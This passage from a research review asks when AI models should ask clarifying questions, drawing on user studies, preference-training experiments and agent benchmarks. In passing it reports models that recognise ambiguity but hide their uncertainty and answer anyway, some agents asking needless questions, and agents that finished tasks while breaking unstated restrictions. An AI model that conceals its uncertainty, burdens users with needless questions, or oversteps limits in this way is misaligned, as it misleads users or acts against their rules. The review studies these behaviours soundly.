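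Understanding is never perfect, so people aim for a level "sufficient for current purposes". That level depends on what the conversation is for, and two people talking to each other may set it differently. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son a game, where the father keeps checking long after the son thinks he has understood. Two annotators can differ in the same way over the football request if one imagines that the user is just curious and the other imagines that the user is researching an article.

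How people reach that level depends on effort. Clark and Brennan adopt the principle from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986) that people try to minimise their combined effort, not just their own. This helps explain why underspecified requests are so common, since a short request followed by a question can take less total effort than a request that covers every detail in advance.

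The same principle can also be a reason to answer directly. Every extra turn takes effort, and Clark and Brennan argue that changing speakers takes more effort in typed conversation than face to face, so people try to do more in each turn. A direct answer also shows how the assistant understood the request if it names Burrow rather than giving only "$55 million a year".

Unlike a human partner, an assistant can write a long answer with little effort, but the user still has to read it, and answering a question takes the user's time as well. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists overly long replies among the patterns that hinder grounding, along with leaving the person to do most of the work of reaching an understanding. Both asking and answering can put that work on the user, so the principle of least joint effort doesn't settle which is better.

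### How far people agree on when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues' 2023 study included a small check on whether people ask questions at the same moments. Two people who worked as therapists or counsellors independently wrote the next message at 50 points in emotional-support conversations. Their agreement on when to ask a clarifying question, measured by kappa, was about 0.48, compared with 0.36 for follow-up questions and 0.29 for acknowledgments.

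Only four of the 100 messages were clarifying questions, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that the kappa, which looks like moderate agreement, may be inflated. The published numbers are consistent with one writer asking three times and the other once, with both asking at the same point only once. Without that one match, kappa would have been about −0.03. The check is therefore very weak evidence of how far people agree on when to ask.

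Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied a larger set of clarifying questions, 182 from 100 conversations during a building task in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't build. The other, the builder, placed blocks on the architect's instructions. The questions were only weakly linked to ambiguous wording. Of 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "that" or "the red end", the researchers found only one that was close to what a later clarifying question was about.

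Much of this ambiguity was harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" covers. But players did ask about missing task details, such as "what color blocks?" The decision model plausibly explains the difference. With six colours to choose from and no hint, a guess is wrong five times in six, whereas the meaning of "that" is usually obvious and a misplaced block is easy to move.

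Builders also often acted first and then checked with "like that?", similar to a mixed reply. Acting first didn't always save work. One builder, told "now the same thing on the other side", went ahead without asking and later had to revise extensively. Madge and colleagues describe what people do, but they didn't test whether asking would have led to better results overall.

People can agree much more closely on whether a request is ambiguous. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two of its authors labelled 80 search queries as clear or ambiguous and disagreed on only four, for a kappa of 0.875. They knew the project's definitions, so outsiders would probably agree less. In *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), a paper on questions about images, pairs of annotators agreed about ambiguity 73.5 percent of the time in one pilot and 79.5 percent in another, without correction for chance.

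None of these studies asked the same people both whether a request was ambiguous and whether the assistant should ask about it. The decision model suggests they would agree less on the second question, because the answer also depends on how much a clarifying question would burden the user and how serious a wrong guess would be.

### Preferences made up on the spot

The explanations so far assume that annotators have preferences to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt. They argue that "measurement validity is logically prior to preference aggregation", meaning that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

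A non-attitude, where the annotator has no opinion, differs from a constructed preference, which rests on real considerations but may change when different ones come to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues take their examples from PRISM, a dataset in which some people scored the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers suggest that the neutral reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. A clarifying question can also seem balanced or evasive.

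Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 57 percent of them as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. Those percentages describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common either problem is among all labels. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. But a direct answer and a sensible clarifying question may often be too close in quality for people to have a stable preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related question of what a preference label measures when several replies to the same request are acceptable.

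Repeat ratings of the same pair could show how many annotators have firm preferences. Suppose half the annotators choose the question and half choose the answer. If they all have firm preferences, everyone will make the same choice the second time. If they are all choosing at random, only half will. If a share s has firm preferences and the rest choose at random, the proportion of repeated choices will be

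s + (1 − s)/2

Under this formula, the 68 percent repeat rate in the small study of remembered preferences would mean that people had firm preferences in only 36 percent of cases. That study wasn't about clarifying questions, but the figure illustrates that people can repeat most of their choices even when most of their preferences aren't firm.

A changed choice doesn't prove that the annotator had no preference. Someone whose dislike of questions, c, is 0.14 is just below the threshold of 0.15 and will prefer the question. If the same person later puts the chance that the user meant the NFL at 75 percent instead of 70, the threshold falls to 0.125 and they will prefer the answer, even though c hasn't changed. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that if an annotator picks one reply 75 percent of the time, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

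Changing the details between ratings would help separate close calls from arbitrary choices. If annotators learn that the user lives in Madrid, those who choose for the reasons in the model should shift from Burrow towards the question. Swapping which reply appears on the left shouldn't affect their choice.

Repeat ratings would still not show whether annotators disagree about what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. An annotator who always takes it to mean informative might mark down clarifying questions every time and so look reliable. To detect this kind of disagreement, developers would have to ask annotators how they interpreted the word.

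## What do people prefer when they use an assistant that asks?

People who use an assistant for their own purposes usually like good clarifying questions, sometimes even when the questions delay the answer. Poor questions can leave them less satisfied than no questions. Users can judge the questions better than most annotators because they know what they meant and see what each question led to. But in an experiment from November 2026, people who had answered clarifying questions checked the replies less and accepted more of the faulty ones.

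### Choosing between a question and a list

An early test of these preferences still relied on people who weren't using the assistant themselves. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) gave crowd workers 100 ambiguous factual questions, with three workers per question, and described two ways of handling them. The assistant could answer every interpretation of the question, or it could ask which one the person meant and answer only that. For example, a question in the paper's dataset about the NFL's all-time passing leader comes with a clarifying question about whether to count the playoffs.

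A majority of the three workers preferred the clarifying question for 59 of the 100 items and the full list for 33, with no majority for the other eight. Most of these majorities were two to one. All three workers chose the clarifying question for only 23 items and the list for five.

Workers who liked the clarifying question called it easy, concise and interactive, while those who preferred the list found it clearer and more specific. Lists get longer with more readings, and the three workers unanimously chose the list only when there were three or fewer.

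The test probably made clarifying questions look better than they are in practice, because workers read a description in which they would get an answer that fitted what they meant. Real clarifying questions don't always lead to one. For example, one question in the dataset is who currently chairs the African Union Commission, and the clarifying question offers a choice between the fourth, third and second chairman. Someone who doesn't know who the chairman is probably can't answer that. The workers also didn't need the answers, and they never compared a clarifying question with an ordinary direct answer.

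### Good and bad questions in web search

*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) measured how often people searching the web clicked on clarifying questions shown with their results. Click rates varied by as much as 500 percent between question templates. Most clicks came when a query had many possible meanings, or when people had assumed one meaning and noticed the ambiguity only after searching. In the second case, for example, a soccer fan might search for the highest-paid football player and get a page about the NFL.

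People will answer many questions if they seem to be making progress. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users looking for a particular product answered between 11 and 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 66 and 84 percent of users found the system helpful. But 12 to 17 percent of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for, so even willing answers can mislead the system.

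The quality of the question makes a large difference. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that high-quality questions improved people's search performance and satisfaction. Low- and medium-quality questions did harm, and the researchers suggest that people may be better off without them.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues studied how the quality of questions affects a whole search session. They had 89 people carry out searches such as finding information about Bellevue, a city in Washington state. A high-quality question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A medium-quality question asked whether the person wanted Bellevue in Nebraska, and a low-quality one asked what they would like to know about a hospital called Bellevue in New York. The table compares sessions without questions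 to sessions that showed questions of only one quality.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Rated helpful | Rated unhelpful | Correct results found | Session time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 50% | 1.86 | 67 seconds |
| Low quality only | 3.00 | 22% | 70% | 2.17 | 69 seconds |
| Medium quality only | 3.63 | 50% | 33% | 1.58 | 56 seconds |
| High quality only | 3.65 | 72% | 12% | 2.96 | 90 seconds |

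High-quality questions did best on every measure except time. But when the search engine showed a question after every search, people were no more satisfied than without questions (3.32 against 3.33), even if some of the questions were good. An early low-quality question was also hard to make up for. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a high-quality question followed a low-quality one, compared with 3.33 where both were high-quality.

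The row for medium-quality questions shows why satisfaction and success need separate measurements. People who saw these questions were more satisfied than people who saw none, but they found fewer correct results. People who saw low-quality questions were less satisfied than those who saw none, but found more correct results. These differences in correct results weren't statistically significant, and the study had only four search tasks, so the pattern may not be real. The satisfaction score for medium-quality questions also fits poorly with the harm that the larger study found.

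### People's own health questions

For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google recruited people with health questions of their own, rather than telling participants what to search for, as in the Bellevue experiment. They ran three rounds of interviews, revising their question-asking assistant, called a "Wayfinding AI", after each round, and then ran a larger survey.

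In the first round, ten people with questions about symptoms each tried two versions in random order. One version listed possible causes immediately, with clarifying questions underneath. The other asked only questions for at least four turns before suggesting any causes. Eight of the ten preferred the question-first version. One participant said it was more like talking to a doctor and inspired confidence because it seemed to want to know more before answering.

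Both versions asked questions, so this round doesn't show whether people would choose an assistant that asks over one that answers directly. It does suggest that waiting for an answer doesn't necessarily put people off. An annotator who read only the first turn would have seen one reply that listed several possible causes and another that listed none.

In one conversation, the assistant's questions drew out a detail that a correct, direct answer would have missed. The participant asked for the normal range of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot, and the assistant asked about recent test results, symptoms, existing conditions and medication. The participant gave only a test result at first, but three messages later mentioned taking hydroxyurea, a drug that can lower platelet counts. Even after asking these questions, the assistant later mistook a fall in the participant's platelet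 count for a rise, and the participant had to correct it.

For the second round, Sayres and colleagues recruited 11 people with a wider range of questions, including how to treat conditions they already knew they had. They compared an ordinary model with an assistant derived from it that gave an immediate answer along with clarifying questions. Six people preferred the assistant that asked questions, three preferred the ordinary model, and one had no preference. Those who preferred the ordinary model generally thought its answers were comprehensive and that their question didn't need narrowing down.

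Only one of ten participants directly answered the assistant's questions, though nearly everyone had in the first round. The replies were long and the questions didn't always appear in the same place, so some people missed them. Others saw them but didn't think they had to answer. One participant took them as rhetorical questions to think about.

This makes the six-to-three result harder to interpret. Participants who preferred the asking assistant said its questions led them to more relevant results, but most of them can't have got those results by answering the questions directly. The questions may have given them ideas about what to ask next. Some participants also supplied the missing facts in other ways. For example, one told the assistant to be more specific for a 56-year-old woman.

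The researchers then changed the layout. In the third round, 12 people tried a version that always put its questions at the end of the reply, and another that put the questions and the answer in separate columns. Six preferred two columns, four preferred one column, and one had no preference. When the researchers hid the answer behind a button, everyone wanted it visible.

In the final study, 130 participants used both the two-column asking assistant and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model it was based on. They spent at least three minutes with each, asking a question of their own. The order was random, and they didn't know which assistant was which. They rated each assistant and then compared the two.

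| What participants judged | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Asking assistant better | Asking assistant better |
| Relevance of its questions | Asking assistant better | Asking assistant better |
| Tailoring to their situation | Asking assistant better | Asking assistant better |
| Understanding of their goal | Asking assistant better | Asking assistant better |
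| Efficiency | Asking assistant better | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
| Help in achieving their goal | Not asked | No clear preference |
| Which they would use next time | Not asked | No clear preference |

The result for relevance of questions means little, because the ordinary assistant asked no question in 90 percent of its first replies. The last row matters more because it comes closest to a real choice. People found the asking assistant more helpful and better tailored to them, but they showed no clear preference for using it on a future topic.

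One possible reason is that the benefit depends on the topic. People who wanted to know what was causing a symptom had longer conversations with the assistant that asked questions, averaging 5.0 turns compared with 3.3. On other health questions, conversations with it were slightly shorter, though that difference could be chance. Someone whose next question is about diet may not expect the assistant to need to ask so much.

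As Sayres and colleagues acknowledge, the final study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the two-column screen, which only the asking assistant had. That assistant's users also had the best answer so far in view the whole time, so they never had to forgo an immediate answer to get a better one later. So the study is better evidence for answering and asking together than for asking first. It also measured only people's impressions, not whether either assistant's medical information was correct.

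### What people do with the answer

*Is That Clear?*, the November 2026 experiment, studied what people do after they answer an assistant's questions and receive its reply. Its 180 participants worked through everyday decisions such as renting an apartment, planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two clarifying questions about each decision, and the other half got a reply straight away.

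Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For the smart lock, one part required installation within a week but left open whether to install the lock oneself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked only about preferences, and only for two of the three parts.

Language models generated the paragraphs in advance, and the researchers checked them. Software assembled each reply from these paragraphs, so the researchers could control the mistakes in it. Each participant saw three replies of about 200 words. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. A faulty smart-lock reply might respect the person's wish to fit the lock but include a bracket that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the reply with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen. They either accepted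 the reply unchanged or marked the parts they wanted to change.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the reply unchanged (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
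| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant. People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood their needs better. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17 percent agreed that answering took extra effort.

Several other differences could be due to chance. Of those who had answered questions, 81 percent agreed that this made them trust the final reply more, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in their scores on a general measure of trust or in their use of the sources attached to each reply. The lower rate of error reporting mentioned earlier (30 percent against 38) isn't statistically significant either (p = 0.14). People later said they had noticed the error in 40 percent of faulty replies after questions and 50 percent without them, but this difference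 isn't significant (p = 0.075). The evidence that people accepted more faulty replies after questions is therefore firmer than the evidence that they spotted fewer errors.

In the group that answered questions, results depended on where the error was. The next table shows that group's results for faulty replies only, split by whether the assistant had asked about the part of the decision that contained the error.

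| | No questions | Error in a part not asked about | Error in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole reply | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the error | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Later said they had noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

When the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, people accepted it and named it at about the same rates as people who had answered no questions. Nearly all the extra acceptance came from errors in parts they had discussed with the assistant. The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant for both acceptance and naming the error.

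The researchers offer two explanations. Once people have answered a question about installation and seen their answer in the reply, they may treat installation as settled and forget the one-week deadline. Or they may like the paragraph because it does what they asked for. The experiment can't distinguish between these, because only people who answered questions got replies that followed their stated preferences. In the other group, and for the part the assistant didn't ask about, the software picked between the two options at random.

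This also means some of the extra acceptance is justified. A randomly chosen option matches the person's preference half the time, so without questions, all three paragraphs would match in one reply in eight (½ × ½ × ½). After two questions, two paragraphs were certain to match and the third had an even chance, so all three would match in half the replies. People have good reason to accept a well-fitting reply more often and spend less time on it. Requests for a different option on grounds of taste fell from 19 to 11 percent, which is what a good clarifying question should achieve.

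Replies that better match people's preferences may explain part of the rise in accepted faulty replies. Someone who hasn't noticed the late bracket may still reject the reply because they don't want to install the lock themselves. The experiment's figures count this as rejecting a faulty reply, even though the person missed the error. Once the assistant has asked about installation, that person no longer has this reason to reject the reply and accepts it. To find out how much of the effect comes from answering questions, researchers would need a third group whose replies matched their preferences without the assistant asking anything, perhaps by using a survey from the week before.

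People who answered questions were no worse at telling good replies from bad ones. They accepted correct replies 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with 22 points for the other group. The groups differed in how willing they were to accept replies of either kind.

Whether that is a good thing depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 10 in every 100 replies broke a requirement and acceptance rates stayed as they were in the experiment, asking questions would lead people to accept about 13 or 14 more correct replies and about one more faulty one. If half the replies were faulty, people would accept about seven or eight more correct ones and six or seven more faulty ones. Most people would welcome the first result if a mistake meant returning a pair of earbuds, but many would refuse the second if it meant signing a lease they couldn't afford.

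In the experiment, two-thirds of the replies were faulty, and the decisions had no real consequences for anyone. People may check more carefully when they are spending their own money, or less carefully when errors are rare.

### What users know and what they miss

Annotators who didn't take part in a conversation are poor judges of how it went for the user. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, took conversations in which people had acted out an emotional situation with a chatbot and then rated it. They had other people read and rate the same conversations. The correlation between the users' and readers' ratings was 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The readers also barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.05 and 0.11).

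The readers agreed with the users much more closely when scores were averaged for each chatbot, with a correlation of 0.97. Outside readers may therefore be good enough to tell which of two assistants is better overall, but unreliable about which conversations went well. Preference training, however, relies on judgments of individual replies, where the readers did badly.

Some of the mismatch was probably noise, since GPT-4 reached a conversation-level correlation of 0.58 with no more access to the users' thoughts than the human readers had. The chatbots were older systems built for empathy, so the figures may not apply to clarifying questions.

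Still, someone rating the long replies from the second round of health interviews couldn't have known from the text that most users would overlook the clarifying questions or take them as rhetorical. The rater would have seen sensible questions and might have given the assistant credit for them. In discussing how developers evaluate health assistants, Sayres and colleagues similarly point out that ratings made afterwards by other people may not match the preferences of the users themselves.

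Users know whether they noticed a question, could answer it and found it annoying, but they are less reliable judges of whether the final answer is right. Participants in *Is That Clear?* rated their satisfaction before the researchers told them about the errors. In both groups, two of every three replies broke a requirement, yet participants who had answered questions rated the assistant 5.3 out of 7.

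Users can also be satisfied by qualities of a question that have little to do with finding out what they want. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), a study of web search, defines a useful clarifying question as one that leads to higher user satisfaction. By that definition, questions did better if they were long, subjective or positive in tone, or if they focused on a particular aspect of the search. A question might therefore score well for its tone even if the user's answer made no difference.

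A more reliable test of a clarifying question would also check whether the reply the user accepted meets their requirements, and whether it is better than the reply they would have got without the question. *Is That Clear?* could check the requirements because it set them and planted the errors itself. In ordinary requests, users leave many requirements unstated and may not think of them until something goes wrong.

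## Does preference training make assistants ask less?

Preference training probably makes assistants ask less, but there is little direct evidence. In the main experiments, it made clarifying questions less well timed but did not consistently make them rarer. Chat assistants have rarely asked what an unclear request meant, and this was true of most of those in a May 2026 study. Some recent AI agents ask much more often, and at least one developer trains its assistant to do so.

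### From a mild preference to a habit

The argument that preference training makes assistants ask fewer questions starts from the single turn that annotators see. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2023) suggests that annotators with different tastes may still agree on obvious qualities of a single reply, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity. A reply that only asks a question, such as which sport the user meant, contains little that can be judged for accuracy. Preference data would then favour replies that look immediately useful, and training would make the assistant produce more of them.

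To check whether preference data does this, the researchers searched for questions in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preference pairs. They found that 13.77 percent of preferred replies contained at least one question, compared with 18.35 percent of rejected replies. Given the size of the dataset, that gap is far too large to be chance.

The two percentages imply that when only one reply in a pair contained a question, that reply won at most 43 percent of the time, which is 13.77 / (13.77 + 18.35). If many pairs had questions in both replies, its share was lower.

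That preference is mild, but training can amplify it. The imaginary assistant from the first section has only two possible replies and starts out giving each half the time. If annotators choose the question 43 percent of the time and β is 0.1, then under the ideal solution the assistant asks in only about 5 percent of its replies.

The UltraFeedback count is weak evidence about clarifying questions, though. An AI judge supplied the preferences, so the count doesn't show what people like. The search also picked up every kind of question, including follow-ups such as "Would you like more tips?" and quiz questions the user had requested. Some replies with questions may also have lost for unrelated reasons, such as a factual error.

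### Tracking a model through training

Shaikh and colleagues also trained their own model and measured how its questions changed. They first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) with the UltraFeedback pairs. They saved ten copies of the model at even intervals during each stage.

The researchers tested each copy on 100 emotional-support conversations between people. For each message the human supporter had written, the model read the conversation up to that point and wrote its own. GPT-4 then classified the messages as clarifying questions, follow-up questions, acknowledgments or none of these. The researchers measured how often the model asked questions and used kappa to measure how closely it matched the human in when it asked them.

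Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on kappa. During DPO, kappa for clarifying questions fell as training went on, with a correlation of −0.78 between kappa and training steps (−1 would be a perfectly straight decline). Kappa also fell for follow-up questions (−0.70) and acknowledgments (−0.89).

The researchers then tested existing versions of another open model, Llama 7B, that had been trained on human preferences. This partly addresses the objection that UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI. One version was trained with DPO and another with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a reward model.

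| | Clarifying questions (share of messages) | Kappa with human | Follow-up questions (share of messages) | Kappa with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05% | – | 27.87% | – |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.47% | 0.12 | 20.03% | 0.18 |
| Mistral, then DPO | 0.93% | 0.10 | 15.99% | 0.15 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 2.24% | 0.14 | 15.21% | 0.19 |
| Llama, then DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 | 11.21% | 0.12 |
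| Llama, then PPO | 2.58% | 0.07 | 12.12% | 0.13 |

Follow-up questions became rarer in all three comparisons, but clarifying questions became roughly twice as common in Mistral, slightly rarer in Llama after DPO and more common after PPO. Their agreement with the human supporters fell in all three.

These changes are based on very few questions. The set-up implies about 1,100 supporter messages, so Mistral asked roughly five clarifying questions before DPO and ten after it, while the human supporters asked about 34. The kappas imply that Mistral asked at the same point as the human two or three times both before and after DPO, so its kappa fell because it asked more questions at other points. They also imply that Llama's matching questions dropped from about five to two or three.

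The published margins of error for Mistral's kappas, ±0.16 before DPO and ±0.13 after, are also much larger than the difference between the two kappas. The correlation of −0.78 measures how steadily agreement declined over ten copies from a single training run, not how far it declined.

Matching the human supporter is an imperfect standard. As an earlier section described, there is hardly any evidence that two counsellors would ask questions at the same moments, so a question asked at a different moment from the supporter's isn't necessarily a bad one.

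Some of the decline may also begin before preference training. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 7B asked clarifying questions in 3.01 percent of its messages, almost exactly the human rate. Fine-tuning lowered this to 2.24 percent, a bigger drop than DPO caused afterwards. Mistral was fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of example conversations with few questions to imitate. The assistant asks at least one question in only 11.83 percent of UltraChat's samples.

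So the experiments support the hypothesis better for follow-up questions than for clarifying ones. The measured effects are also much smaller than the drop to 5 percent in the two-reply example, perhaps because real training stops long before the ideal solution and the preference pairs reward many things besides not asking.

### Telling an assistant to ask

If preference training only suppressed a skill the model already had, an instruction alone might restore it. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when it needed to verify its understanding or resolve an ambiguity, but not to overdo it.

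Follow-up questions rose from 10.76 to 42.32 percent of messages, far above the human rate, and clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.16 percent. The follow-ups were also somewhat better placed, with kappa rising from 0.12 to 0.26. But kappa for clarifying questions fell just below zero, which is what the formula gives if none of the 13 or so came at a point where the human had asked one.

GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a similar problem. Prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

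### What happens in real conversations

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh and colleagues studied usage logs instead of the simulated messages they had used earlier. They used about 55,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data, and about 13,000 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they included 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini classified every turn.

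| | AI assistants | People playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that say more than was asked | 45% | 5% |
| User turns that correct the assistant or restate the request | about 23% | about 7% |

Users of AI assistants clarified three times as often as the assistants did. A clarification from a user is often a sign that the assistant's reply left them unsure of something. The assistants also often wrote long replies that might cover what the user wanted, instead of asking.

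The 2 percent figure alone doesn't show that AI assistants ask too little, because the people playing assistants clarified at the same rate, though their users may have made clearer requests. The researchers warn against direct comparisons for reasons like this. The users' behavior is better evidence. People corrected or restated far more often with an AI assistant, and those who did so once tended to need to again. In WildChat, users corrected or restated at 12 percent of first opportunities, but at 30 percent when their previous turn had already been a correction or restatement.

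A clarifying question might have prevented some of these corrections, but not all, because users also correct assistants that understood the request and got the answer wrong. The logs also can't show whether preference training was responsible, since they contain no conversations with the same models from before that training.

### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests, from the WildChat logs. They trained a model to predict from the request alone how the user would respond next, then picked requests for which the prediction was confident and correct. One user wrote only "I need to remove a heart", and another asked what causes tailbone pain.

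The scoring depends on what the user did next. If the user had to correct, restate or clarify, the assistant should have asked a clarifying question. If the user built on the reply, the assistant should have asked a follow-up question. If the user did none of these, the assistant should have asked nothing.

The seven assistants, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23.23 percent, below the 33 percent expected from choosing at random. They chose correctly on 96.09 percent of the requests that didn't call for a question and 2.22 percent of those that did. An assistant that never asked a question would score about 24 percent, close to the seven assistants' average.

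Some of the "failures" are debatable. Plenty of people who ask about tailbone pain would like a list of common causes, but RIFTS marks that reply as wrong. Its labels for when a question is needed are based on the user's next turn, but a user who asks for clarification after reading a useful list may have been glad to get it first.

Llama 3.1 8B rose to 54.48 percent when the researchers used a forecaster to decide when to add an instruction to ask. That is a large improvement from a small change, but the forecaster had an advantage because it had learned to make the same kind of prediction that the researchers had used to choose the test requests. Forecasting was much harder on ordinary WildChat requests, where the average score was 0.61 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

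### Spotting ambiguity without asking about it

An assistant might fail to ask because it doesn't detect the ambiguity, or because it detects it and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these cases. They took 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, where people had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Ten models first answered the questions, then judged in a separate test whether each one was ambiguous.

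The table shows six of the ten. An AI judge decided whether each answer contained a clarifying question, and mixed replies counted.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
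| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The models other than GPT-4 labeled most ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked clarifying questions about fewer than one in twenty. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards replies annotators find helpful, which they say teaches models not to reveal uncertainty.

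The evidence for the "knowing" in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for the "not showing". Most of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B and Claude 3.5 Haiku also asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. If these two models asked more often without getting better at judging when to ask, they would mostly add needless questions.

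Su and Cardie had no versions of the models from before preference training, so their explanation remains a conjecture. They also instructed the models to answer, which encouraged direct answers. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages reduced asking further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 2.3 percent of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3 percent with them, even though the passages couldn't show which meaning the user intended.

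### Reasoning models and coding assistants

Models that reason at length before replying don't necessarily ask more clarifying questions. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on 1,311 maths problems that lacked essential information. In one, a bicycle is travelling and the task is to find its speed in inches per second. The models asked for the missing information only about a quarter of the time, and about half the time when the prompt told them they could.

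Preference training may not be the main reason assistants ask less. Models learn to reason largely from problems that have a definite answer and need no clarification. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on long chains of reasoning, they found signs that this could weaken the models' ability to ask questions.

Programming tests from July 2026 show a similar shortfall. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer questions than the tasks required. Claude asked slightly fewer with thinking mode on. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities.

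### Do agents now ask more?

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, provide the clearest evidence that some current systems do ask clarifying questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tested three agents on office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for questioning a simulated user. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

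When these agents did ask, they often asked late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through the task, and Claude asked its first at 50 percent. In a separate experiment with shorter tasks, telling agents the missing goal 10 percent of the way through raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 0.40 to 0.78. Telling them at 70 percent made no difference.

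*LHAW* (2026), a study of similar tasks, found that agents asked both too much and too little. In runs where the agent asked something, an AI judge flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38 percent and Gemini models for asking too little in 31 percent.

A larger experiment suggests that the software around a model can affect how often it asks questions more than the choice of model does. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) combined five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses, the programs that decide what information a model sees and run its tools. On tasks with ambiguous or missing information, agents asked questions in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6 percent with the fourth, NullClaw. Average rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models.

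The benefit of asking also depended on what information was missing. Huang and colleagues estimated how much agents' success rates would have risen if every question they asked had received a complete answer. When the task left out the goal, the rate would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. When it left out a restriction, such as which files the agent mustn't open, the rate would have risen only from 0 to 3.2 percent. Agents rarely asked about restrictions, which are hard to ask about when nothing in the request suggests they exist. In 77.5 percent of the tasks with a missing restriction, agents finished the task but broke the rule they hadn't been told about.

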